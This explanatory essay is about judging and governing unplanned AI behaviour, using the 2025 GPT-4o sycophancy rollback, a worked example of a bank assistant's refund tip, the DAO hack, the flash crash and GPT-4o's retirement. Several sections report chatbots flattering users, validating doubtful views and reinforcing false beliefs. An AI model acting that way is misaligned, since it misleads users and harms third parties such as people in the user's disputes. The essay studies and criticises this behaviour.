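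Researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. People who talked to the flattering one rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The study measured intentions straight after the conversation, so it can't show how many fewer apologies people made. According to Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on AI flattery, the study had 2,405 participants and appeared in the journal *Science* in March 2026.

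The five standards give different verdicts on the chatbot's answer to the woman:

| Standard | What bears on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy | Bad, for an OpenAI model |
| Purpose | The answer comforts her but gives her no outside view | Good if she came for comfort, bad if she came for advice |
| Effects on the user | She is more satisfied, and surer of a doubtful opinion | Mixed |
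| Effects on others | Her sister is less likely to get an apology | Bad |
| Endorsement on reflection | Nobody has asked her again after she has heard her sister's side | Unknown |

Another experiment shows why the last row is hard to fill in. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. Participants preferred a chatbot that agreed with them, but those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more. People evidently want both comfort and insight, and the ratings don't show which they would keep if they could have only one.

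Judgments made under different standards can conflict. No formula resolves these conflicts, and averaging the judgments would hide them. Serious harm to outsiders deserves extra weight because they did not choose to use the system and can't opt out of it. The judge should also record which standard decided the outcome, so that someone who ranks the standards differently can see where they disagree.

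### How OpenAI released a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

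A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. (OpenAI has not published its real scores or weights.)

| Weights (primary/ratings) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 0.64 + 0.10 = 0.74 | 0.48 + 0.18 = 0.66 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

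Training favours the frank answer under the first weights and the flattering one under the second, although neither answer has changed and the primary signal still scores the frank one higher.

OpenAI's standard tests of the updated model generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

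Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI maintains that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in the hands-on testing and that some were more worried about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the concern never got beyond that channel. Either way, OpenAI knew that some experts had doubts but launched the model because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

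The update lasted only a few days:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI started releasing it.
- **Friday 25 April:** The release was complete, and users soon began to complain. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.
- **Sunday 27 April:** OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery.
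- **Monday 28 April:** It began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Friday 2 May:** It published its detailed account and promised new launch rules.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But it dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was one of the versions Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, meant when he called the last couple of updates too sycophantic. OpenAI did not restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

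Before this, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Under the new rules, problems with hallucination (made-up facts), deception, reliability or personality can block one too. OpenAI committed to blocking launches over these problems based on indirect measurements or expert judgement, even when A/B results look good. Testers' concerns now formally count in the decision, though somebody still has to act on them when the user figures are excellent.

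### What user approval is evidence of

Companies should still listen to their users, whose complaints helped end the update within days. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence because a rating of a single answer captures only the first reaction, and a compliment that pleases someone the first time may annoy them by the tenth. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI admits that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

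Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received more approval than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, approval was well below average where people had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its judgements, and many of these people showed regret. Approval was above average where people had adopted false beliefs. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm only when users have recognised it. The study didn't measure how the same people would have rated a different answer, so it can't show that they liked these conversations because of the disempowering content.

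OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with advice that people come to regret, but it won't help with false beliefs, because someone who still believes a conspiracy theory a year later will still be satisfied. People's approval on reflection is reliable only if they know the facts, so whoever judges the behaviour has to check those facts separately.

The bias towards flattery is also far from universal. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences between AI answers. On average, people somewhat preferred the more validating answers, but ties were common, and the largest preferences for validation often occurred where agreement was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used publicly available reward models to score answers to prompts in which the user had stated something mistaken.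 Each prompt had 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on only roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Someone judging a system's behaviour therefore shouldn't assume that a popular answer is a flattering one.

A direct test is better than guessing from ratings. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends varying the user's stated position and measuring agreement and correctness separately. The bank could ask its assistant about the same overdraft fee twice, once as a customer who thinks the bank broke its own terms and once as a customer who thinks it followed them. If the assistant agrees both times, one of the answers is wrong. Sympathy should not count as a failure, since the assistant can acknowledge that a fee is upsetting without agreeing that it was improper. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing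 language models for well-being, warns that rewarding affirmation teaches models to confuse sympathy with agreement.

### Bug or feature

For decades, game designers have been deciding whether to keep unplanned behaviour, and they have more reason than a bank to tolerate it. Whitson argues that developers must encourage some unpredictable play while restraining the rest, because players tend to abandon games that never change. The people involved also want different things. Publishers want income, developers want good reviews, and devoted players want harder games than casual players do.

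*Ultima Online*, an online fantasy game launched in 1997, had "rares", objects that players were never supposed to own. Koster's *How UO rares were born* explains that the game had fixed objects, which shipped on a CD, and movable ones, which the server controlled. Sometimes a designer made a vase movable by mistake, or staff covered a hole in the sea with a movable patch of water. If nobody had locked the object in place, a player could take it, and in many cases the server created another at the next restart. Players searched for these objects by moving the mouse over every tile in the world. A patch of water still worked after a player took it, so its owner could fish in it. Some rares sold on eBay for hundreds of dollars.

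The developers fought the practice for a few weeks. When they removed "true black" dye, an accident the game's artists hated, scarcity pushed its price up further. Then they accepted the rares, and players built museums for them. Every rare was a fault under the written specification, but collecting gave players a new game they enjoyed, and players' enjoyment was the purpose of the project. Koster, who worked on the game, is defending a decision he is proud of. He also concedes that the same freedom led to house break-ins and players killing one another, some of it very damaging.

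Other developers have judged exploits by their effects. PC Gamer's *When bugs become features* reports that players of *Deep Sixed* recorded the mating calls of prey and played them to distract predators. The developers feared that this would make survival too easy, but they found that it gained players only a few seconds, and kept it. In *WizMUD*, players used shrink potions to make objects enormous, and the server crashed whenever one of these objects hit a windchime, so the developers removed the windchimes. A judge can likewise ask which part of a behaviour causes the damage before condemning all of it.

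Repetition can also change whether a behaviour is judged good or bad. For *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games*, Backus (2025) interviewed six players, all graduate students from one department, and found that the type of bug mattered less to them than its context, its outcome and how often it happened. One player enjoyed a bug for the "first 15 times" before it became annoying. The sample is very small, but ChatGPT's goblins could also amuse people at first and annoy them later. A judge should therefore read several conversations by the same customer in order, because a random sample of single answers won't show the effect of repetition.

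### When the judge gains from the verdict

Electronic Arts (EA) published *Mass Effect 3* in 2012 and *Dead Space 3* in 2013, both full-price games that also sold items for real money. In *Mass Effect 3*, a glitch gave players many times the normal ammunition for one of the strongest weapons, which let them earn the game's currency quickly. In *Dead Space 3*, players could leave a place, return and collect the same materials again. Backus, summarising an earlier study, reports that the developers patched the *Mass Effect 3* exploit but called the *Dead Space 3* one a feature because it did not directly replace what players could buy.

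The contrast is less clear than that. Engadget's *Dead Space 3 resource farming glitch won't be patched, is intentional* (2013) describes the second exploit as another way around the game's payments. But it was slower than paying and gave players no advantage over rivals, whereas the *Mass Effect 3* glitch worked in multiplayer. EA said the *Dead Space 3* exploit was deliberate. Some players believed this because earlier games in the series had worked similarly. Others suspected that EA wanted to avoid more bad publicity, since critics were already attacking it for charging extra in a full-price game. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right, because EA was judging the exploit with its own income and reputation at stake.

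OpenAI had a similar conflict of interest. The number of people who returned to ChatGPT each day was evidence about the April update, but the company also wanted to raise that number. The pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that its newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Staff with such a target will find it hard to see a popular behaviour as a fault.

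The bank's departments and customers have interests in the refund tip that could bias the assessment. The bank can reduce this bias by writing down its standards, and what result would count as bad, before anyone sees the effect on revenue. The departments that gain or lose should give evidence, but somebody else should write the assessment.

### Functions and harms that nobody has noticed

One reasonable argument for being slow to remove unplanned behaviour is that it may be useful in ways nobody has noticed. In 1949, the sociologist Robert Merton used the term "latent functions" for consequences that people neither intend nor recognise. One of his examples was the Hopi rain ceremony, which doesn't produce rain but may strengthen a scattered group by bringing its members together. Someone who judged the ceremony only by rainfall would see no reason to keep it.

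Suppose the bank's assistant begins each answer by restating the customer's question. Some customers may use the restatement to notice when the assistant has misunderstood which account they mean. If a manager removed it as padding to save time, the bank might not discover that customers relied on it until payments started going wrong. Flattery may have had some value too, since the people who protested when OpenAI later withdrew GPT-4o evidently missed something in its warmth.

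Merton's argument is a good reason to investigate a behaviour before removing it, but a poor reason to keep it indefinitely. He held that harmful consequences can be latent too, and he rejected the assumption that every lasting custom must serve some purpose. When ChatGPT was flattering people in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported that the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. Their report does not establish how much the flattery contributed, but it does show that the absence of reported harm in OpenAI's records was no reassurance, because nobody there had been looking for that kind of harm.

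Harm to outsiders is even easier to miss. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely than the other chatbot to mention the person the user was in conflict with, or that person's point of view. So someone reading only the transcript would learn little about the person most likely to be harmed.

The bank's level of caution should depend on how much harm a wrong judgement could do. If a behaviour is mild and easy to reverse, the bank can leave it in place for a fixed period while it investigates. If serious or lasting harm is plausible, the bank should restrict the behaviour before investigating. Anyone who defends a behaviour by claiming that it serves a hidden function should name that function and propose a way to test for it.

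### A written assessment of the refund tip

Ines Duarte, the bank's monitor, wants to know whether the refund tip does harm that customers wouldn't report. The tip might make an overdraft seem free, so that people overdraw more often. Her analysts can check this because the assistant gives the tip in only about 40% of its answers about overdraft fees, and chance partly determines who sees it.

Suppose that of 1,000 customers who asked similar questions, 400 saw the tip and 600 did not. Within 60 days, 31% of the first group and 29% of the second were overdrawn again. The margin of error for the difference, at 95% confidence, is

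1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 × (1/400 + 1/600)) ≈ 0.058, or about 6 percentage points.

The observed rise of 2 points is therefore compatible with anything from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 8. The analysts have neither found harm nor ruled it out.

Duarte's assessment might then read as follows. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | When customers ask about overdraft fees, the assistant often adds that they may ask for a refund. |
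| Standards | The bank's instructions neither require nor forbid the tip. It serves the purpose of answering questions but adds work for staff. The remaining standards depend on the evidence below. |
| Evidence | The tip is true. Refund requests have risen from 100 to 110 a day, or 70 more a week. Staff grant 60% of them, at an average of €30, so the extra refunds cost about €1,260 a week. Formal complaints about fees have fallen from 50 to 38 a week, which may be a benefit nobody had expected. Answers with the tip get more thumbs-up, but this assessment gives that little weight. |
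| Views on reflection | A month later, analysts telephoned 200 customers who had seen the tip and asked for a refund, and explained how staff decide. Of these, 168 wanted the assistant to keep mentioning refunds, including 35 of the 60 whose requests staff had refused. |
| Who gains | About 42 customers a week who get money back, and possibly the complaints team. |
| Who loses | The bank, which pays the refunds; the staff who handle the requests; about 28 customers a week who ask and are disappointed; and customers outside the app, who pay the same fees without hearing that they can ask. |
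| Verdict | Good on balance, with a reservation: some answers leave out that staff may refuse. |
| Confidence | High that the tip is accurate and that most customers who use it welcome it. Moderate that it does more good than harm overall. Low on repeat overdrafts, and on whether customers who write less fluently see the tip as often as others. |
| Dissent | The head of finance believes the bank meant discretionary refunds for customers in difficulty, and that the tip turns them into a discount for anyone who asks. She expects the cost to grow as word spreads. |
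| What would change the verdict | A larger sample showing that the tip raises repeat overdrafts by 3 points or more; staff refusing more than half of the requests; a marked difference in who sees the tip; or any answer that promises a refund. |

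## Deciding who may keep it or end it

Duarte judges the refund tip good on balance, but her assessment doesn't settle whether it stays. Her only power is to pause a topic for up to five working days. The head of finance, who disagrees with her verdict, has no authority over the assistant. Someone has to hold the right to decide, and the choice of who holds it can change the outcome even when everyone accepts the same evidence.

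### Why the holder matters

Suppose nobody yet knows whether a behaviour is harmful. Let p be the probability that it is, B the benefit of leaving it in place for a day if it is harmless, and H the harm of leaving it in place for a day if it is harmful. On average, another day is worth (1 − p)B − pH. Suspending the behaviour is worth zero, so it is better to suspend when

pH > (1 − p)B

p > B/(B + H)

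With B at 1 and H at 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%.

Suppose the builder gets the whole benefit but bears only 2 of the 9 units of harm, while users and outsiders bear the rest. Its threshold is then 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. If p is 20% based on the evidence, another day is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 to everyone together, but 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = +0.4 to the builder. The builder would therefore keep the behaviour and someone who counted all the harm would suspend it, even though both had read the evidence correctly.

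A decision-maker can also be biased towards suspending the behaviour. An official who would be blamed for 4 units of harm but credited with only 0.1 of benefit would suspend it once the probability of harm exceeded 2.4%. Someone who bears harm and gets no benefit would suspend it at any probability above zero. Making the builder pay for all nine units of harm would lower its threshold to 10%, but some victims never find out what harmed them, so liability lowers the threshold only part of the way.

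People with the authority to decide may also look at different levels of a system. In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, Daniel Trusilo gives the example of drone swarms, in which individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable. An engineer responsible for individual drones might want to end this behaviour, while a commander responsible for the swarm might want to keep it.

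### Builder, deployer or public authority

The builder can claim the right to decide because it alone can trace a behaviour to the training and remove it there, and because it bears the cost of keeping old versions running. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar reason when it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that retiring models "allows us to focus on improving the models most people use today".

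Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, objects that providers make these decisions while users bear the results. Large organisations can protect themselves by contract, but individuals and small firms usually can't. The risk of losing paying customers may lead a company to fix harm those customers notice, but it doesn't protect the joint account holder who never sees the conversation, or a user who enjoys being flattered.

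The deployer has a claim to decide because it knows the setting. The bank knows what a refund costs and which customers are in difficulty, and it will have to answer their complaints. But its decision to keep a behaviour lasts only as long as the provider keeps the model. In its shutdown schedule, OpenAI promises business customers at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for the last dated versions of GPT-4o, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and the schedule lists no reason for the difference. A large deployer can negotiate longer access, and OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. A smaller deployer can run an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw.

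People who favour a public authority point out that it can consider harm to people who have no contract with either company. But officials who get blamed for accidents and get no credit for useful products will tend to suspend systems too readily. The usual answer is to limit the authority to serious harm, roughly as the AI Act does, and leave the rest, including the refund tip, to companies.

### The people affected

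The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation channels, some for centuries, without ruining them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight principles behind the arrangements that lasted. Three of these are that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, that monitors are users or answer to users, and that disputes go to a quick, cheap, local forum. For instance, farmers who share the canals around Valencia elect the officials who run them, and these officials meet on Thursdays to settle disputes over water.

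She argues on practical grounds that users know the local conditions, notice early when a rule has stopped working, and are more willing to follow rules they helped to write. By this standard the bank's arrangement has a gap, because Duarte answers to the chief risk officer and the auditors but not to any customer.

Computer scientists Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis applied these ideas to software in 2012, writing six of the eight principles as logical rules for agents that share a resource. In their simulations, groups that followed the principles lasted longer and kept more members. Monitoring also used resources, so the designer had to balance the amount of monitoring against how often agents cheated.

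*A Norm Emergence Framework for Normative MAS* (Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget, 2020) separates the right to request a rule change from the right to make it. An agent that finds a rule harmful, or sees a better one, sends a request with its reasons to a specialist agent. The specialist drafts a rule and defends it to other specialists. If enough of them agree, the draft goes to a final decision-maker that can see the whole system. This may be a person where mistakes could be catastrophic. An agent whose request fails can learn why and try again. The paper proposes this design without testing it, but the design gives users influence without requiring them to understand the whole system.

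AI companies have consulted the public on how their models should behave, without giving participants the right to decide. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting list shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on it. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge model answers, compared their views with its Model Spec, and changed some passages. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers.

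The main objection to giving users a vote is scale. Valencia's farmers know one another and depend on the same canals, while a chatbot's users are millions of strangers. Most of them will never vote, and those who do may have unusual interests. *A Review of DAO Governance* (Han, 2025) describes how votes weighted by wealth give power to large holders ("whales"), whose interests may differ from those of ordinary users. Ostrom's answer for larger systems was to organise them in nested layers, with small groups deciding local matters.

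Random samples help as well. Duarte's calls to 200 customers are a better guide to what customers want than an open poll, which would mostly attract people who had won or lost a refund. But she called only customers who had seen the tip and asked for money. For a product like the bank's assistant, affected people should have a right to be heard and to appeal, but the decision should be made by someone who must also consider the costs.

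### The view that nobody should decide

Some people think nobody should have the right to decide whether unplanned behaviour stays. They hold that when a program carries out an agreement, the code is the agreement, so whatever it permits is legitimate. Nobody can then favour friends or change the terms halfway through. The best-known test of this view came in 2016.

The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. Investors contributed ether, Ethereum's currency, and a program on the ledger held the money and carried out their votes. Under the fund's terms, the code took priority over any description of it in ordinary language.

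The program had a flaw: it sent ether to an investor who made a withdrawal before it updated the record of that investor's balance. In June 2016 someone wrote a program that responded to each payment by requesting another, and the fund paid again because its records still showed the old balance. The attacker took ether worth more than $50 million, according to *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025). *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) reports that The DAO held around 15% of all ether and that the attack affected about 30% of that. The attack therefore affected roughly 4.5% of all ether.

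*Secure-by-design smart contract based on dataflow implementations* (2023) points out that the attacker technically broke none of the fund's rules. An open letter in the attacker's name also argued this. But no investor had meant to agree to what the attacker did.

Nobody could simply give the money back, either. Fortune (2016) describes how a group of friendly hackers tried to take it back by what amounted to theft, and partly succeeded. The fund's rules gave everyone else some time, because they held the attacker's ether in a new fund that could not pay out immediately. One developer named 16 July as the "somewhat 'official'" deadline for acting, according to Bank Innovation's *As Decision Time Nears, Ethereum Community Still Torn Over DAO Attack Fix*.

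Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, asked the community about an interim measure called a "soft fork", under which miners, the operators who process transactions, would refuse to move the ether. Todd, in *The Ethereum DAO Bailout Needs A Coin Vote*, explains that such a freeze is at least in theory temporary and can only hold funds in place, while a "hard fork" breaks the ledger's rules and could create money from nothing. Developers abandoned the freeze when researchers found that attackers could use it to clog the network. The remaining options, with the deadline approaching, were a permanent remedy through a hard fork or no remedy at all.

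An online poll gave each ether one vote. The online marketplace OpenSea reports 3.96 million votes for reversing the theft and 0.57 million against, which agrees with the 87.28% majority given in *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019). Ethereum's co-founder, Vitalik Buterin, later put turnout at only 4.5%, according to Golstein's *Vitalik Buterin* (2017). If the fund's 12 million ether was 15% of the total, there were about 80 million ether, and the 4.53 million votes represent a slightly higher turnout of 5.7%.

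With turnout that low, any large holder could decide the result. The attacker's share, 4.5% of 80 million, was 3.6 million ether. If the attacker could have voted with it, the count would have been 4.17 million against and 3.96 million for, and the theft would not have been reversed.

Nobody had fixed a winning margin in advance. Buterin wrote before the deadline that there was no "75% threshold" or anything similar, and Todd asked how anyone could tell whether a poll was rigged. Five days before the change, Wilcke (2016) wrote in *To fork or not to fork* that neither the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the network's development, nor any other single entity could make the decision. On 20 July, Buterin (2016) announced in *Hard Fork Completed* that the new software had moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could recover their money, and that roughly 85% of miners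 had adopted the software.

*The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* describes this as an emergency step by a fairly small group of influential people, which miners, exchanges and users then ratified by going along with it. That seems right. The poll lent the step some legitimacy, but people made the decision when they chose which software to run. They still had to decide despite the code, and they had to improvise a procedure for doing so in a month.

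Defenders of the code reply that a ledger people have rewritten once can be rewritten again, perhaps for a worse reason. The risk is real, but never rewriting the ledger lets whoever first finds a flaw decide the outcome. According to Golstein, Buterin later held that any meaningful norm is hard to write out in full. He preferred to combine several sources of authority, including developers, coin holders, users and established norms, so that none could control the outcome alone.

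The dissenters carried on with the old ledger, which became Ethereum Classic, and the theft still stands there. Users of a company's product rarely have that option. Disputes in systems with no owner may often end in a similar split. Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, note that no one can centrally control all the agents on the web, so a website operator who objects to some agents' behaviour can refuse to deal with them but cannot end it.

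### Cancelling trades after the flash crash

Stock exchanges have the authority to undo transactions, and they used it on a large scale on 6 May 2010. That afternoon the main US share indices fell 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. They traced the crash to one large automated sale of futures and the way other firms' trading software reacted to it, an interaction that no rule had described and nobody had planned.

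An automatic interim measure helped to stop the fall. At 2.45 p.m. a safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the affected contract for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. Nobody had to decide whether to halt trading at that moment, because the exchange had set the trigger beforehand.

The trades already made were harder to deal with. Some shares had changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000, because software had matched orders with placeholder prices that dealers never expected anyone to use. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator agreed to cancel all trades made between 2.40 and 3 p.m. that were priced more than 60% away from the last price before 2.40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. The exchanges could already cancel "clearly erroneous" trades under their rules, but they chose the 60%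 threshold that evening, and Nasdaq told its members that they could not appeal.

For a share that had stood at $40, the cut-off was $16. An investor who had sold at $15.90 got the share back, while one who had sold at $16.10 permanently lost $23.90. Buyers could also be harmed. If a trader had bought at $15.90 and resold at $35, the purchase was cancelled but the sale stood, so the trader had to find another share to deliver.

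A wide threshold can sensibly be defended because it cancels only trades at prices nobody could have thought genuine and leaves most bargains alone. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their earlier price. But people who choose a threshold after the event can see whose trades fall on each side of it, so even an honest choice looks suspicious. Many firms complained to the regulators that the process had not been transparent. The regulators added that firms unsure whether their trades will stand may be less willing to buy in a crash, when buyers are most needed.

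In September 2010 the SEC approved thresholds fixed in advance, including 30% for events that affect more than 20 stocks. Under that rule, the investor who sold at $16.10 would also have got the share back.

### GPT-4o and the cost of taking something away

OpenAI could withdraw GPT-4o without anyone else's agreement. On 7 August 2025 it released GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Paying customers got the model back as an option. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

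OpenAI explained that some subscribers had needed time to move work such as creative brainstorming to newer models, and had liked GPT-4o's warmth. It said that newer models now had controls for tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This percentage is a poor measure of how much users lose when the model is removed. In a service with 500 million daily users, 0.1% is 500,000 people. Free users could not choose the model, and a daily count doesn't show how much each person depends on it.

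OpenAI ran into what software engineers call Hyrum's law, after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright. It holds that once a system has enough users, it no longer matters what its makers promised, because "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". If a program happens to return a list in alphabetical order, someone will write software that fails when the order changes. This dependence, or reliance, makes a behaviour hard to remove even when nobody promised it.

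*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described dependence at work, where people had built routines around the model's particular habits, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A model that scores better on tests doesn't replace the particular model these users relied on or were attached to.

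Lack of choice seems to have made the protest angrier. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the rest. Among the 31 posts that used words like "forced", the share was 51.6%. These are associations in a small sample of posts from 381 accounts.

Wu's much larger collection of 61,846 posts runs to March 2026, so it also covers the final retirement. In 46% of the posts that made a specific demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them. In 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o, and in only 1% did they ask for compensation. Wu used a language model to sort the posts and had not finished checking how reliably it identified demands. People who post under a protest hashtag are also not typical users. Even so, many of the most committed protesters objected to how OpenAI made its decision as well as to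 the decision itself.

Reliance also changes the threshold for suspending a behaviour. If suspension causes disruption worth S a day, suspending is worth −S instead of zero, and the condition becomes

p > (B + S)/(B + H)

With B at 1, H at 9 and S at 2, the threshold rises from 10% to 30%. At the 20% probability used earlier, someone who counted everyone's interests would now leave the behaviour in place. If a company puts off a decision for a year, quickly removing a behaviour it should have removed earlier may therefore be expected to do more harm than good.

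VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* relays critics' argument that the campaign was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who calls such attachment a safety concern. Since OpenAI had to withdraw flattering behaviour from GPT-4o in April 2025, these concerns are a good reason not to treat the volume of protest as proof that a behaviour is good. They don't justify ignoring the protesters, though, because someone who has come to depend on a model for comfort is hurt by losing it, whatever caused the dependence.

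Much of that hurt depends on how the builder removes the behaviour. S is largest on the first day and falls as people adapt, while H continues every day that a harmful behaviour stays. Where the harm is moderate, a builder can close the behaviour to new users, tell existing ones when it will end, and let them adjust. OpenAI's reversal had roughly this effect, turning a sudden removal into a transition of about six months. The company would have lost less trust if it had begun that way.

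The campaign to keep GPT-4o has continued since the model was withdrawn. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a proposal of 7 October 2026 that OpenAI should publish GPT-4o's weights as an archive. The proposal does not ask for the training data or methods. Publishing the weights would give users the kind of exit that Ethereum's dissenters had. It would also end OpenAI's ability to correct or withdraw the model, so it suits outdated behaviour better than behaviour that people have reason to think harmful.

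### An allocation for the bank

The bank can avoid most of these problems by setting a procedure before it needs one. The table adds a decision-maker and an appeal process to the bank's existing monitoring arrangement. As before, the names and time limits are invented.

| Step | Who | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Duarte or her deputy, Wolny, without asking anyone | At once, for up to five working days |
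| Confirm, narrow or lift the pause | The chief risk officer | Before the five days end; an extension lasts at most 20 working days |
| Hear evidence | Leila Haddad, director of retail banking, hears the departments that gain or lose, the staff who deal with the results, the provider's engineer, and a random sample of customers that includes people who do not use the app | Within 10 working days of receiving the assessment |
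| Keep, limit or remove | Haddad, in writing, with the standard that decided the matter and a date for review | Within 20 working days of receiving the assessment |
| Appeal | Any customer, employee or department may appeal to a panel of three: a non-executive director, a consumer advocate from outside the bank, and a manager whose department is not involved | 15 working days to appeal; 10 for an answer |
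| If nobody confirms a pause | It continues where Duarte has recorded that serious harm is plausible, and otherwise lapses | Automatic; the board's audit committee is told the same day |
| If nobody decides | The verdict in Duarte's assessment takes effect for three months | Automatic; the audit committee is told the same day |

Pausing is easy to reverse, so one person can do it alone. A lasting decision needs someone who bears the consequences of either choice. The refunds come out of Haddad's budget, and she also answers for customers who leave. She still has little reason to consider harm to people who aren't customers, so the panel includes an outsider, and she cannot lift a pause that the chief risk officer has confirmed.

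The people she hears have no vote, but they can read her written reasons and appeal to the panel, whose members the audit committee appoints. During an appeal, the behaviour stays as it was before her decision, except that any restriction remains if serious harm is plausible. The bank gives customers 30 days' notice before removing something they have come to use, unless serious harm is plausible.

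Without the rows for missed deadlines, Haddad could keep any behaviour by not opening the file. If she misses a deadline, Duarte's verdict applies for three months, which puts some pressure on Haddad to decide, since she may not like the result. This gives Duarte a little power, so a panel of customers reads a summary of her log twice a year to hold her accountable to the people affected, as Ostrom's principles suggest.

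A smaller firm could merge several of these roles, but the person who hears an appeal should never be the one who made the decision. A regulator's order overrides any internal table, and the provider can still train the tip out of its model for every customer at once. The bank's contract should therefore give the bank time to test any replacement before the provider withdraws the old version.

After receiving the assessment of the refund tip, Haddad spends two weeks listening to the head of finance, the complaints team, the provider's engineer and a dozen customers who bank by post or in a branch. Several of these customers are annoyed that app users hear about refunds and they don't. On the fourteenth working day she decides to keep the tip, but the assistant must always add that staff may refuse, and the bank must print the same information on paper statements. She sets a review for six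 months later, or sooner if any of the conditions Duarte listed is met.

The head of finance appeals for the reasons she gave in Duarte's assessment. The panel lets the tip stay but accepts that nobody has limited its cost. It orders Haddad to reconsider if the extra refunds exceed €2,500 a week, about twice the current level, for four weeks in a row.

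## Changing the rules

Haddad's decision to keep the refund tip, with a warning that staff may refuse, does not affect customers until somebody implements it. An engineer could add a sentence to the bank's instructions the same afternoon, and that might be enough. Having the provider retrain the model could take months.

### From a quick instruction to a new law

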